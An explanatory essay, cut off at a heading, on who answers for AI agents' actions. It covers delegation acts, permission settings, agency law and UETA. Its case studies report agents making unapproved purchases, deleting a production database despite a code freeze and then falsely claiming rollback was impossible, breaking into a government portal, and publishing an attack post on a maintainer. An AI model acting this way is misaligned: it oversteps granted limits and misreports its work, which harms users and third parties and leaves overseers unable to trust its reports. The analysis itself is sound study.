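# Does launching an AI agent make a person responsible for what it does?

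## What does it mean to delegate to an AI agent, and who could answer for what follows?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks through tools, accounts or other software. People use agents to shop, send email, book travel and edit files. Sometimes an agent does something its user did not want, such as buying the wrong item, deleting data or harming a stranger. One proposal is to hold the person who launched or authorised the agent responsible for what it does. The proposal's practical effect depends on which act counts as authorising the agent and what "responsible" covers.

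### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot can suggest a shirt, but the user still has to buy it. An agent can open the shop's website, log in and place the order. There is no agreed definition of an agent, as the Singapore government agency IMDA acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Most agents, though, plan and act over several steps, with some independence, towards a goal that the user sets. An agent runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot and mainly adds tools, which are connections that let the model write to a database, control a browser or make a payment.

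IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on the tools and systems it can reach. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide when and how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a person is involved. An agent can have a large action-space but limited autonomy, as when it has the means to buy something but has been instructed not to.

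Handing work to such a system is a form of delegation, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines as transferring authority to a system to carry out a task on a user's behalf. The person or organisation that transfers the authority is the delegator.

Delegation of this kind is now common among consumers. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. A quarter of them used it daily, and shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI launched its equivalent, Dots, for Pro subscribers in September. It extended Dots to the Plus plan worldwide on 2 December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*,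 and switches it on by default for large organisations on its Enterprise plan.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives an example of how delegation can go wrong. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30, but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway, through an account the user connected weeks earlier. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the company behind the agent has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task the user set.

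### The people in the chain

Several parties had a hand in that order, or felt its effects:

- The model developer trained the language model.
- The provider supplied the agent to the user. OpenAI and Meta are both developer and provider, while other companies build agents on models that they license.
- The delegator is the user who asked for the search.
- Third parties are people and firms outside the arrangement between user and provider. Here they are the retailer and the payment service. In other cases the third party is a stranger whose data the agent deletes.

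The shirt example has no deployer, meaning an organisation that puts an agent to use in its own work or service. If the same thing happened in an office, there would be one, and the delegator would be harder to identify. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* explains that some apps use a connection set up by a workplace administrator. Suppose a clerk launches the shirt search through such a connection. The employer granted the access and the clerk gave the instruction, so "the person who authorised the agent" could mean either.

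In a June 2026 overview of American law, the law firm FKKS expects that courts will not treat agents as legal persons, since an agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. A human or company would therefore have to answer for what an agent does. American law has not settled who that is, and the firm doubts that one answer will fit every case. IMDA warns that when several actors are involved at different stages of an agent's life cycle, accountability can be spread so thinly that organisations need to assign it explicitly.

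### Four acts that could count as the moment of delegation

A user of a current agent may authorise it in at least four separate acts, sometimes weeks apart, so the proposal to look back to "the moment" may have no single moment to refer to.

Connecting an account usually comes first. For the apps that ChatGPT can use, the user signs in to an outside account, reviews the services and permissions requested, and approves them. The user only partly controls how broad this grant is. OpenAI explains that a user can choose to connect fewer of Google's apps, but must approve every permission requested for the ones chosen. If connecting the account is what makes the user responsible, the shirt order looks like the user's own, because the user agreed to access that was enough to complete a checkout. The retailer will tend to agree, since it receives only a valid access token (the digital pass that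 the connection creates). *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on agents that run continuously, argues instead that holding a user's credential is poor evidence that the user authorised a particular action, and that a security system should also establish which agent acted and which part of the user's grant covered the action.

Standing permissions are settings that determine what the agent may do with an account without asking again. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels, though not every account offers all of them: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. Who could answer for the purchase in the shirt dispute depends on the level. If the user had chosen "always ask" and the agent bought the shirt without asking, the software failed to apply the setting, and the provider may have to answer for the purchase. A user who had chosen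 "allow all actions" accepted purchases in advance, under a label that warned of elevated risk. The "low-risk" level is harder to judge because the outcome depends on how the provider's software classifies a $30 purchase. OpenAI lists purchases among the actions that may need additional review, but the user doesn't decide which actions count as low-risk.

Meta gives users of its Muse agent finer control. They can grant permission to read separately from permission to make changes, and can limit either to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A separate system called Sentinel then allows each proposed action, blocks it or refers it to the user. If the agent had had read-only access to the shop, it could still have proposed the order, but Sentinel should have stopped it.

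Most people would say that the user delegates by launching the task. In the shirt example, this is also the only act in which the user mentioned a shirt, a price or a ban on buying. If it sets the scope of the delegation, meaning the actions the agent is permitted to take, then the order was overreach and the user has a good case for not answering for it. That case is weakened by the user's reliance on the model to obey the limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of letting an agent buy a flight. The user can give the agent card details and tell it to keep to a budget, which relies on the model to behave as expected and resist manipulation. Or the user can authorise purchases on a particular booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit. "Do not buy it" was the first, weaker kind of limit, and because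 the instruction stayed with the provider, the retailer had no way of knowing about it.

An agent may also start a task that nobody launched. OpenAI advertises Dots as assistants that find ways to help before the user asks. In one of the company's examples, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user had earlier given the agent a general responsibility, and the agent chose this task itself. *Artificial Id* calls this standing delegation, in which the user sets the limits within which the agent may act without specifying each task.

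Approving a single action comes last and is the most specific form of delegation. ChatGPT may show a card that describes the proposed action and lets the user decline it or allow it once. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval. If the shirt buyer had pressed "allow" on a card that clearly described the order, they would find it hard to disown the purchase, whatever their original instruction was. If no card appeared, the user never agreed to this purchase, and the provider has to account for the missing check.

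These acts can also happen in a single tap. Some approval cards offer an "always allow" button for eligible personal accounts. A user who pressed it to approve an order of socks would also create a standing permission, and a later shirt order might rely on it. Providers have a reason to offer such shortcuts. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step may begin to approve by reflex, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has authorised them before.

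### What "answering" can mean

The word "responsible" covers at least four things. Attribution means treating the agent's action as a particular person's action. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a loss. A duty to explain requires someone to give an account of what happened and produce the evidence. Moral blame is a judgement that someone acted badly or carelessly.

In the shirt dispute, these could fall on different parties. A court might attribute the order to the user under the doctrine of apparent authority, which FKKS describes as protecting a third party who reasonably believes that an agent has authority, based on the conduct of the person it represents. The provider might still have to reimburse the user. The provider also holds the original instruction and the record of what the agent did, so it is the natural party to explain the purchase even if it owes nothing. Few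 people would blame a user who gave a clear instruction, though some might if that user had earlier chosen "allow all actions" without reading the warning. Whether carelessness at the start can justify blame for something unexpected the agent does later is a question for moral philosophy.

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not decide which of the developer, the modifier and the user must pay.

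*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about allocating tasks that also involves a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. One person can transfer all three to another. Authority is also easy to transfer to software, since an agent can hold an access token, but a duty to pay has to rest with a person or a company. South and colleagues use narrower concepts: authentication confirms who someone is, authorisation determines what they may do, and auditability lets others check that the claims and credentials remain unaltered. A system with all three would make attribution and explanation much easier, but it would not settle who should bear the loss.

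### Three versions of the claim

The claim that delegators answer for their agents comes in three versions, and they give different results for the shirt.

Under the strict version, the delegator answers for everything the agent does after launch. The user pays for the shirt even after telling the agent not to buy. Companies already write similar rules into their contracts. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions that Dots take on their behalf, for suitable oversight and for transactions. A user might still object that a forbidden purchase was not "on their behalf". The terms of Moltbook, a Meta-owned site where AI agents post, leave less room for argument. They make users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

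The strict version is attractive mainly because it provides an identifiable human to hold responsible. A retailer or an injured stranger could make a claim without first finding out whether the model, the software around it or the instruction was at fault. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes building this link into the technology, with a digital ownership record that ties each agent to the human responsible for it. A separate credential would give the agent permission to act for a limited time, and the owner could revoke it early.

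Under the scope version, the delegator answers only for actions within the scope granted. This version is attractive because the person agreed to something definite at a particular moment, and others can compare the agent's later conduct with it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) says such a grant should be explicit, specific to a task and revocable, so that permission for one job does not become a general licence to act inside the account. The version also fits how some users see the matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they later objected to unauthorised action rather than incorrect output. The shirt buyer does not answer for the order if the instruction sets the scope, but does if the account connection sets it. Anyone who adopts this version therefore needs a rule for which of the two prevails when they conflict.

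Under the presumption version, the delegator must answer first but can shift responsibility by showing that another party was at fault. The shirt buyer is held responsible until they show, for instance, that the provider's agent ignored a clear instruction. FKKS lists arguments that an injured party might raise against the companies behind an agent, and a delegator could try the same ones. Either could argue that the agent lacked adequate safeguards or a requirement for human approval of high-stakes actions, or that the vendor failed to warn of known limitations or took too little care in testing and monitoring.

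The presumption is attractive because it encourages users to delegate carefully. A user who set narrow permissions and kept a copy of the instruction has much more evidence to offer than one who allowed everything. The presumption matters most when evidence is missing. If the conversation is lost and nobody can establish what the user asked for, the buyer pays for the shirt. Under the scope version, that case can't be resolved until someone decides whether the user must prove that the order was outside the scope or the other side must prove that it was within it.

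## What happened when it was unclear what an agent had been allowed to do?

A real case closely resembles the shirt order. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked an OpenAI agent to find him some cheap eggs, and the agent bought a dozen. For his case and five others from 2025 and 2026, there is enough public information to compare what the delegator allowed the agent to do with what it did.

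### The eggs and the saved card

Operator was an early OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser. According to Fowler's column, which the NZ Herald republished, he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed to log in to his grocery delivery accounts to compare prices, so he supplied the logins without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

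Operator found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. It moved on to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had chosen eggs at $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, the figure in the AI Incident Database. Operator reported a total of $19.68.

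Unlike the shirt buyer, who had forbidden a purchase, Fowler hadn't mentioned one, so his case depends on whether "find" can include "buy". Someone defending the purchase could point out that Fowler had let the agent add eggs to an order, which people usually do when they mean to pay. But he gave that permission for a different shop and to check a price.

OpenAI did not make this argument. Its rule was that Operator should ask the user to confirm any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and it promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user. Under that approach, the software has to ask when the instruction doesn't cover an action, and the user does not have to foresee every action worth forbidding.

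The provider accepted fault, but the charge went to Fowler's card, and he doesn't mention a refund in his column. Under the strict version of the claim, he should bear the charge. Under the scope version, he should get his money back. He would also have a strong case under the presumption version, because he had his instruction in writing and the provider had admitted fault.

### A code freeze that existed only in words

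Jason Lemkin had been much more explicit than Fowler. In July 2025 Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was running a 12-day coding experiment with an agent from the platform Replit, according to NDTV. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", an instruction that SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes from his screenshots. The agent still deleted his production database, which held the live data.

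Any reasonable reading of a freeze forbids deleting the database. The problem was that the agent's access did not match its instructions. It could write to live data while doing development work, and only its own compliance with the freeze prevented it from deleting the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility within days. He wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit began to separate development databases from production databases automatically. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the company also improved its rollback system, which restores earlier versions, and started work on a "planning-only" mode that lets users discuss changes without risking live code. Masad said the company had heard the complaint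 about the code freeze "loud and clear". The separation and the new mode both make the software enforce limits that Lemkin had to ask for.

The agent's own explanations are poor evidence of what went wrong. When asked about the deletion, it produced text saying that it had "panicked" and rating the catastrophe at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It also wrongly reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. If he had relied on the agent's account, he might have given up on data that he could still recover. A provider that owes an explanation therefore has to supply logs rather than rely on what the agent reports.

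Lemkin got his data back, and the refund was to cover his trouble. His case is easy to decide under the scope version, since the limit was in writing and the agent crossed it. The strict version would have made him responsible for a deletion he had twice tried to prevent, on a platform that did not yet separate the two databases for him.

### What Amazon meant by "user error"

Amazon took the opposite position about its own coding agent, Kiro. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent had determined it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*). Amazon publicly replied that the cause was "user error—specifically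 misconfigured access controls—not AI".

Amazon and the employees both accept that the agent worked with a person's access and that this access was too broad. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. They also said that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

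They disagree about whether the agent's choice counts as a cause. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but the engineer would first have had to decide to do so. The permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose it. One senior AWS employee instead blamed the decision to let an agent fix a problem "without intervention", and called the resulting outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

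Neither account gives the instruction the engineer typed. Rebuilding an environment could be a legitimate, if drastic, way to carry out a request to fix a fault, so without the instruction, outsiders can't tell whether Kiro exceeded its task or carried it out badly.

"User error" also doesn't specify which user. It could mean the engineer who set Kiro to work or whoever configured the role that gave the engineer too much access, and in a large company these may well be different people. In Amazon's explanation, the decisive act of delegation was configuring that access. This suits Amazon because it sells Kiro to outside customers, and the same reasoning would leave the loss with the customer if a customer's engineer made the same mistake.

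Here Amazon was provider, deployer and employer at once, so it had nobody outside the company to blame. Amazon stresses that the disruption was small, affecting only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Customers in that region still lost the tool for a time. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so one engineer's permissions are no longer enough.

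### An agent with an anonymous delegator

Unlike Fowler and Lemkin, who knew which company to complain to, Scott Shambaugh did not know whom to hold responsible. He helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement, and he closed the request. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison 2026). The account was operated by an agent named MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a system for autonomous agents.

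The person who had launched it came forward anonymously later that month. Shambaugh published parts of their statement and the agent's instruction file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The delegator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source projects and submit the fixes. They had also told it to blog frequently about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of dealing with messages. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the delegator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

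A separate file, SOUL.md, set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God", told it not to stand down when it was right, and urged it to push back against anyone who tried to bully it. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it told the agent not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and said everything else was "fair game".

The delegator says that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and that nobody read the post before it went up. Even if that is true, the agent had instructions to blog about its dealings with other developers and to push back when challenged. It also had a rule against obnoxious behaviour, under a heading that placed it above the rest, but the file had no test for when pushing back became obnoxious. This makes the scope version hard to apply. The post looks like overreach if the scope was "fix bugs", but much less so if it was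 "everything else is fair game" and the post counted as pushing back. The delegator wrote both, or at least launched an agent that ran on both, and it would be odd if they could escape responsibility by pointing to the narrower one.

The agent may itself have written some of the wording that was in the file when it wrote the post. The file included an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the delegator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared or changed.

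Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the post without direction, a 20% chance that the delegator had ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, he cites a continuous 59-hour run of activity and long posts that came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. He also notes that the delegator is anonymous, could have invented the story and had the means to send messages throughout. These percentages are one victim's careful judgement. Better evidence would be hard to get, because the only activity logs he had were the agent's public actions on GitHub, and the delegator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

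The delegator apologised, according to The Decoder, though Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted. It was also anonymous, so Shambaugh had nobody to claim against for the damage to his reputation. He had some clues to the delegator's location but chose not to publish them because he feared a witch hunt.

The delegator also left the agent running for six days after the attack. When the agent reported the bad reactions, the delegator's only guidance was that it "should act more professional". By then the delegator knew there was a problem, and a rule based only on the launch would not account for their choice to keep the agent running.

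### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI's research team had asked it to research public spending on medicine, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Nobody disputes that the agent was OpenAI's, yet nearly twelve weeks passed before the company told the government about the break-in.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline drawn mostly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public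 files. OpenAI later told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

As with the eggs, the task described a result and, as far as the published accounts show, did not address the means. But Fowler could have authorised a purchase because it was his money, whereas OpenAI's researchers had no power to authorise entry to another organisation's private files. Services Australia would have been just as wronged if they had told the agent to use any method it liked. So when an agent harms a stranger, the wording of the instruction can help to divide responsibility between delegator and provider, but it can't establish what the stranger agreed to. In this case OpenAI was developer, provider, deployer and delegator, so it is the responsible party under all three versions of the claim.

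OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". With so many runs, a person is unlikely to have thought about each one before it started. OpenAI chose to run its agents this way and can be held responsible for that choice, but launching this one task may have involved very little human judgement.

OpenAI waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia on 10 September. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff began assessing the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and several security bodies learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and the choice of mailbox. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security said that if a leading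 AI company couldn't see its agent attacking an outside system in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either unless they monitor what their agents do.

OpenAI confirmed the breach and offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence, which partly meets a duty to explain. Services Australia bore the cost of checking and securing the portal, and the government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Albanese said he would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. His government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

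### When the user says yes and the website says no

Unlike Services Australia, which had no chance to refuse the agent, Amazon refused one from Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon then sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet was accessing Amazon's computers without authorisation.

The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking. It forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or beyond the access granted. Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could shut out a third party even though users had given it permission by willingly sharing their login details. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked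 by the Platform* (2026) explains that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter broke the law.

In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction under the CFAA and a similar California statute, temporarily barring Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from Amazon's site (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Shopping Agent*). The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August.

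The appeal judges reached their result by asking who had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their view that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it had to be either Perplexity or the user who gained access. According to an extract from the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), when a user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The judges concluded that on these facts the user had accessed Amazon, through their own computer. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts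 read an unclear criminal statute narrowly, because they worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove that it was Perplexity that had accessed the website. It did not rule that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort (the law of civil wrongs), and said that it was not creating a new legal regime for agents. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms of service that bind its users.

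Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the decision may give AI developers some protection because it treats the user who launched the agent as the one who acted. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asks where this leaves users and whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. He also expects courts to look more closely at what providers do to help. A large enough contribution would make the provider the relevant actor, but the opinion does not define how large it must be.

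The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case is now back in the district court. The latest reported step came on 21 September, when Amazon filed an amended complaint, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal, because the appeal judges limited their holding to the record before them. These rulings all concern the temporary injunction, and no court has yet decided the case itself.

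Amazon, meanwhile, acted without going to court. On 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" breaches Amazon's conditions of use, and that customers have agreed to those conditions. Amazon thus relied on its contract with the customer, although Meta had made the decision not to withdraw the agent.

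### Sorting the ambiguities

| Kind of ambiguity | Case | What was unclear | Who accepted responsibility | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent instruction | Operator's eggs | Whether "find" included buying | OpenAI admitted a mistake | Fowler, with no refund mentioned |
| Access wider than the task | Replit's database | Nothing in the wording, but the agent's access allowed what the freeze forbade | Replit's chief executive | Lemkin, with a refund promised |
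| Access wider than the task | Kiro outage | Whether broad permissions made the deletion an authorised one | Amazon, as "user error" | Amazon, and customers who lost a tool for a time |
| Conflicting instructions and unknown delegator | MJ Rathbun's blog post | Whether the post counted as pushing back or broke the main rule, who wrote the instructions and who launched the agent | The delegator in part, anonymously | Shambaugh |
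| Silent instruction and permission missing from a third party | Medicare portal | Which methods the research task allowed | OpenAI confirmed the breach | Services Australia |
| Permission missing from a third party | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Whether the user's consent counts when the site refuses | Nobody so far | Undecided |

Looking back to the launch helps most in the egg and database cases. Both delegators had left a written instruction, and comparing it with what the agent did was enough to show that the agent had overreached. The same method would probably help with Kiro if Amazon published what the engineer had asked for. It is much less helpful to Shambaugh, who could not identify the delegator, or to Services Australia, which was not a party to the instruction.

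Wide access made the damage possible in several of these cases, however the instructions were worded. Operator could not have bought eggs without a saved card, and Replit's agent could not have deleted live data if it had been confined to a separate development database. This counts against a rule based only on the instruction, since the person who typed it may have had little control over the agent's access. Lemkin depended on Replit to separate his databases. Fowler had more control because he could have removed his saved cards, but he would have had to realise that logging in to compare prices also let the agent pay.

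These six cases are not a representative sample. The two quick admissions of fault came in unusual circumstances, since Fowler was a newspaper columnist asking for comment and Lemkin had already complained publicly when Masad replied. A user with the same $31 charge and no audience might have received no admission and had to rely on whatever contract law and the payment rules provide.

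## Is a person bound by the contracts their agent makes?

Geoffrey Fowler's card was charged for the eggs before he knew that Operator had ordered them. If he had stopped the payment, the shop could still have argued that he had agreed to buy the eggs and owed the price. Contract law offers two ways of deciding whether he had agreed. In the tool model, the software's act counts as the user's own, as if the user had clicked the button. In the agency model, the user is a principal, meaning a person on whose behalf someone else acts. A principal has to honour a purchase if the agent had, or appeared to have, authority to make it, or if the principal approved it afterwards.

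The models can lead to different results when an agent overspends. Suppose the shirt buyer from the earlier example had wanted the agent to buy a shirt, but for no more than $30, and the agent ordered one for $45.

### If a human assistant had overspent

Agency law developed for people who send other people to do business for them. If the buyer had sent a human assistant to the shop, a court would first look at the assistant's actual authority. This covers whatever the assistant can reasonably believe the principal, here the buyer, wants from what the principal has communicated. An assistant with a $30 limit can't reasonably believe that the buyer wants a $45 shirt, so the assistant would have no actual authority to buy it.

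The principal may still owe the shop $45 under the doctrine of apparent authority, which lets the shop rely on a reasonable belief, based on the principal's conduct, that the assistant was allowed to make the purchase. If the principal has sent the same assistant to the same shop for years and paid every bill, the shop has good reason to think the assistant is allowed to buy a $45 shirt. The $30 limit doesn't help the principal, because the shop didn't know about it. The result would change if the principal had told the shop about the limit, or if the assistant had ordered 300 shirts. It would also change if the shop had only the assistant's word for the arrangement, since an assistant can't create authority just by claiming it.

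Ratification means approving a deal after the agent has made it. A principal can ratify in words, or by doing something that makes sense only if they have accepted the deal, such as wearing the shirt after reading the receipt. They must know the important facts, so wearing the shirt while believing it cost $28 doesn't count. They also can't keep the shirt and pay only $30, because ratification covers the whole transaction. If Fowler had seen the $31.43 charge and then cooked the eggs, the shop could have argued that he had accepted the order.

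Agency law has a rule for cases in which a user's instruction conflicts with the access they gave by connecting an account, which the scope version of the claim needed. The instruction decides the matter between principal and assistant, but when an outsider is involved, the principal is also responsible for the impression they gave that outsider. An online shop sees a customer's account, a working login and a saved card, all of which the customer supplied. A court applying agency law to the $45 order could easily find apparent authority, though it might hesitate if the order was very unusual for that customer.

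When the assistant is human, the principal or the shop may also be able to pass the loss on to the assistant. A principal who has to pay the extra $15 can try to recover it from the assistant for disobeying instructions. If the assistant had neither actual nor apparent authority, the shop can claim against the assistant for pretending to have it. An AI agent has no money, so neither claim can recover anything unless the law redirects it to someone else.

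### Why software is not a legal agent

Legal agency begins when a principal shows that they want someone to act for them and that person consents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model has no legal personality and cannot consent, so the relationship never forms, although the facts can look very much like agency, for instance when an organisation configures an AI agent, gives it credentials and presents it to the public. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, likewise treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

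*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, adds that software cannot hold property or lose a licence, so the penalties that deter misconduct by human agents have no effect on it. It also argues that an AI agent can't give its user undivided loyalty, because the companies that train, host and package the model all set rules for it, and a developer's instructions can override the user's. Divided loyalty is a good reason not to rely on an AI agent as one would on a lawyer or a broker. It has less bearing on whether the user owes the shop $45, since a disloyal human agent can also bind a principal through apparent authority.

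When several companies are behind an agent, it is harder to say whose agent it is. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The airline is the principal, if anyone is, and the traveller is the outsider. If the agent booked a $350 seat, the airline would struggle to argue that the traveller had agreed to the higher price, because its own system had received the limit and failed to apply it. The traveller would be in a weaker position if an independent shopping agent made the same mistake on the airline's website, since the airline might never have learned of the limit.

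The law could instead treat the provider as the user's legal agent. The provider, unlike its software, can consent, owe duties and pay compensation. *Agents Aren't Agents* considers this the only plausible way to fit AI agents into agency law, but points out that parties can modify an agent's duties by contract and that providers use their terms of service to limit what users can recover. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for what Dots do on their behalf and give little sign that the company has agreed to act as anyone's legal agent.

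### What the American statute leaves open

Courts can't simply apply agency law to software, so statutes on electronic contracts have mostly adopted the tool model. The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has enacted. It uses the confusing term "electronic agent" for a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing what it does. The act's official comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it.

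Section 14 allows electronic agents to form a contract with each other even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. It also allows a contract between an electronic agent and a person. *Anumati* (2026), a paper on consent between software agents, interprets section 14 as binding the human principal to these contracts even without their awareness. The section's text is narrower than that. It prevents the shirt buyer from escaping the contract merely because no human looked at the order, but it provides that a contract "may be formed" and leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. The E-SIGN Act of 2000, a federal statute, has a similar rule but expressly requires the program's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

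Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure such as a login worked. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. The shop can therefore use the buyer's account and the connection the buyer set up as evidence that the order was the buyer's. Under section 9, the order's legal effect also depends on the surrounding circumstances and any agreement between the parties. The buyer could argue that the $30 limit was one of those circumstances, but a limit stated only in a private chat with the agent would probably do little to help the buyer against the shop.

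Section 10 of the statute lets an individual undo an order if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must notify the other side promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. A customer who types 11 shirts instead of one on a website with no confirmation page can use this rule, and the shop can't exclude it in its terms.

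In the $45 buyer's case, the error came from software on the buyer's own side, not from a slip by the buyer. Section 10's provision on an individual's error was not written with that kind of error in mind, so the buyer would have to fall back on the general law of mistake, which is much less generous. Someone who mistypes an order may therefore have better protection than someone whose agent disregards a clear instruction.

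### The UN model law and its optional exception

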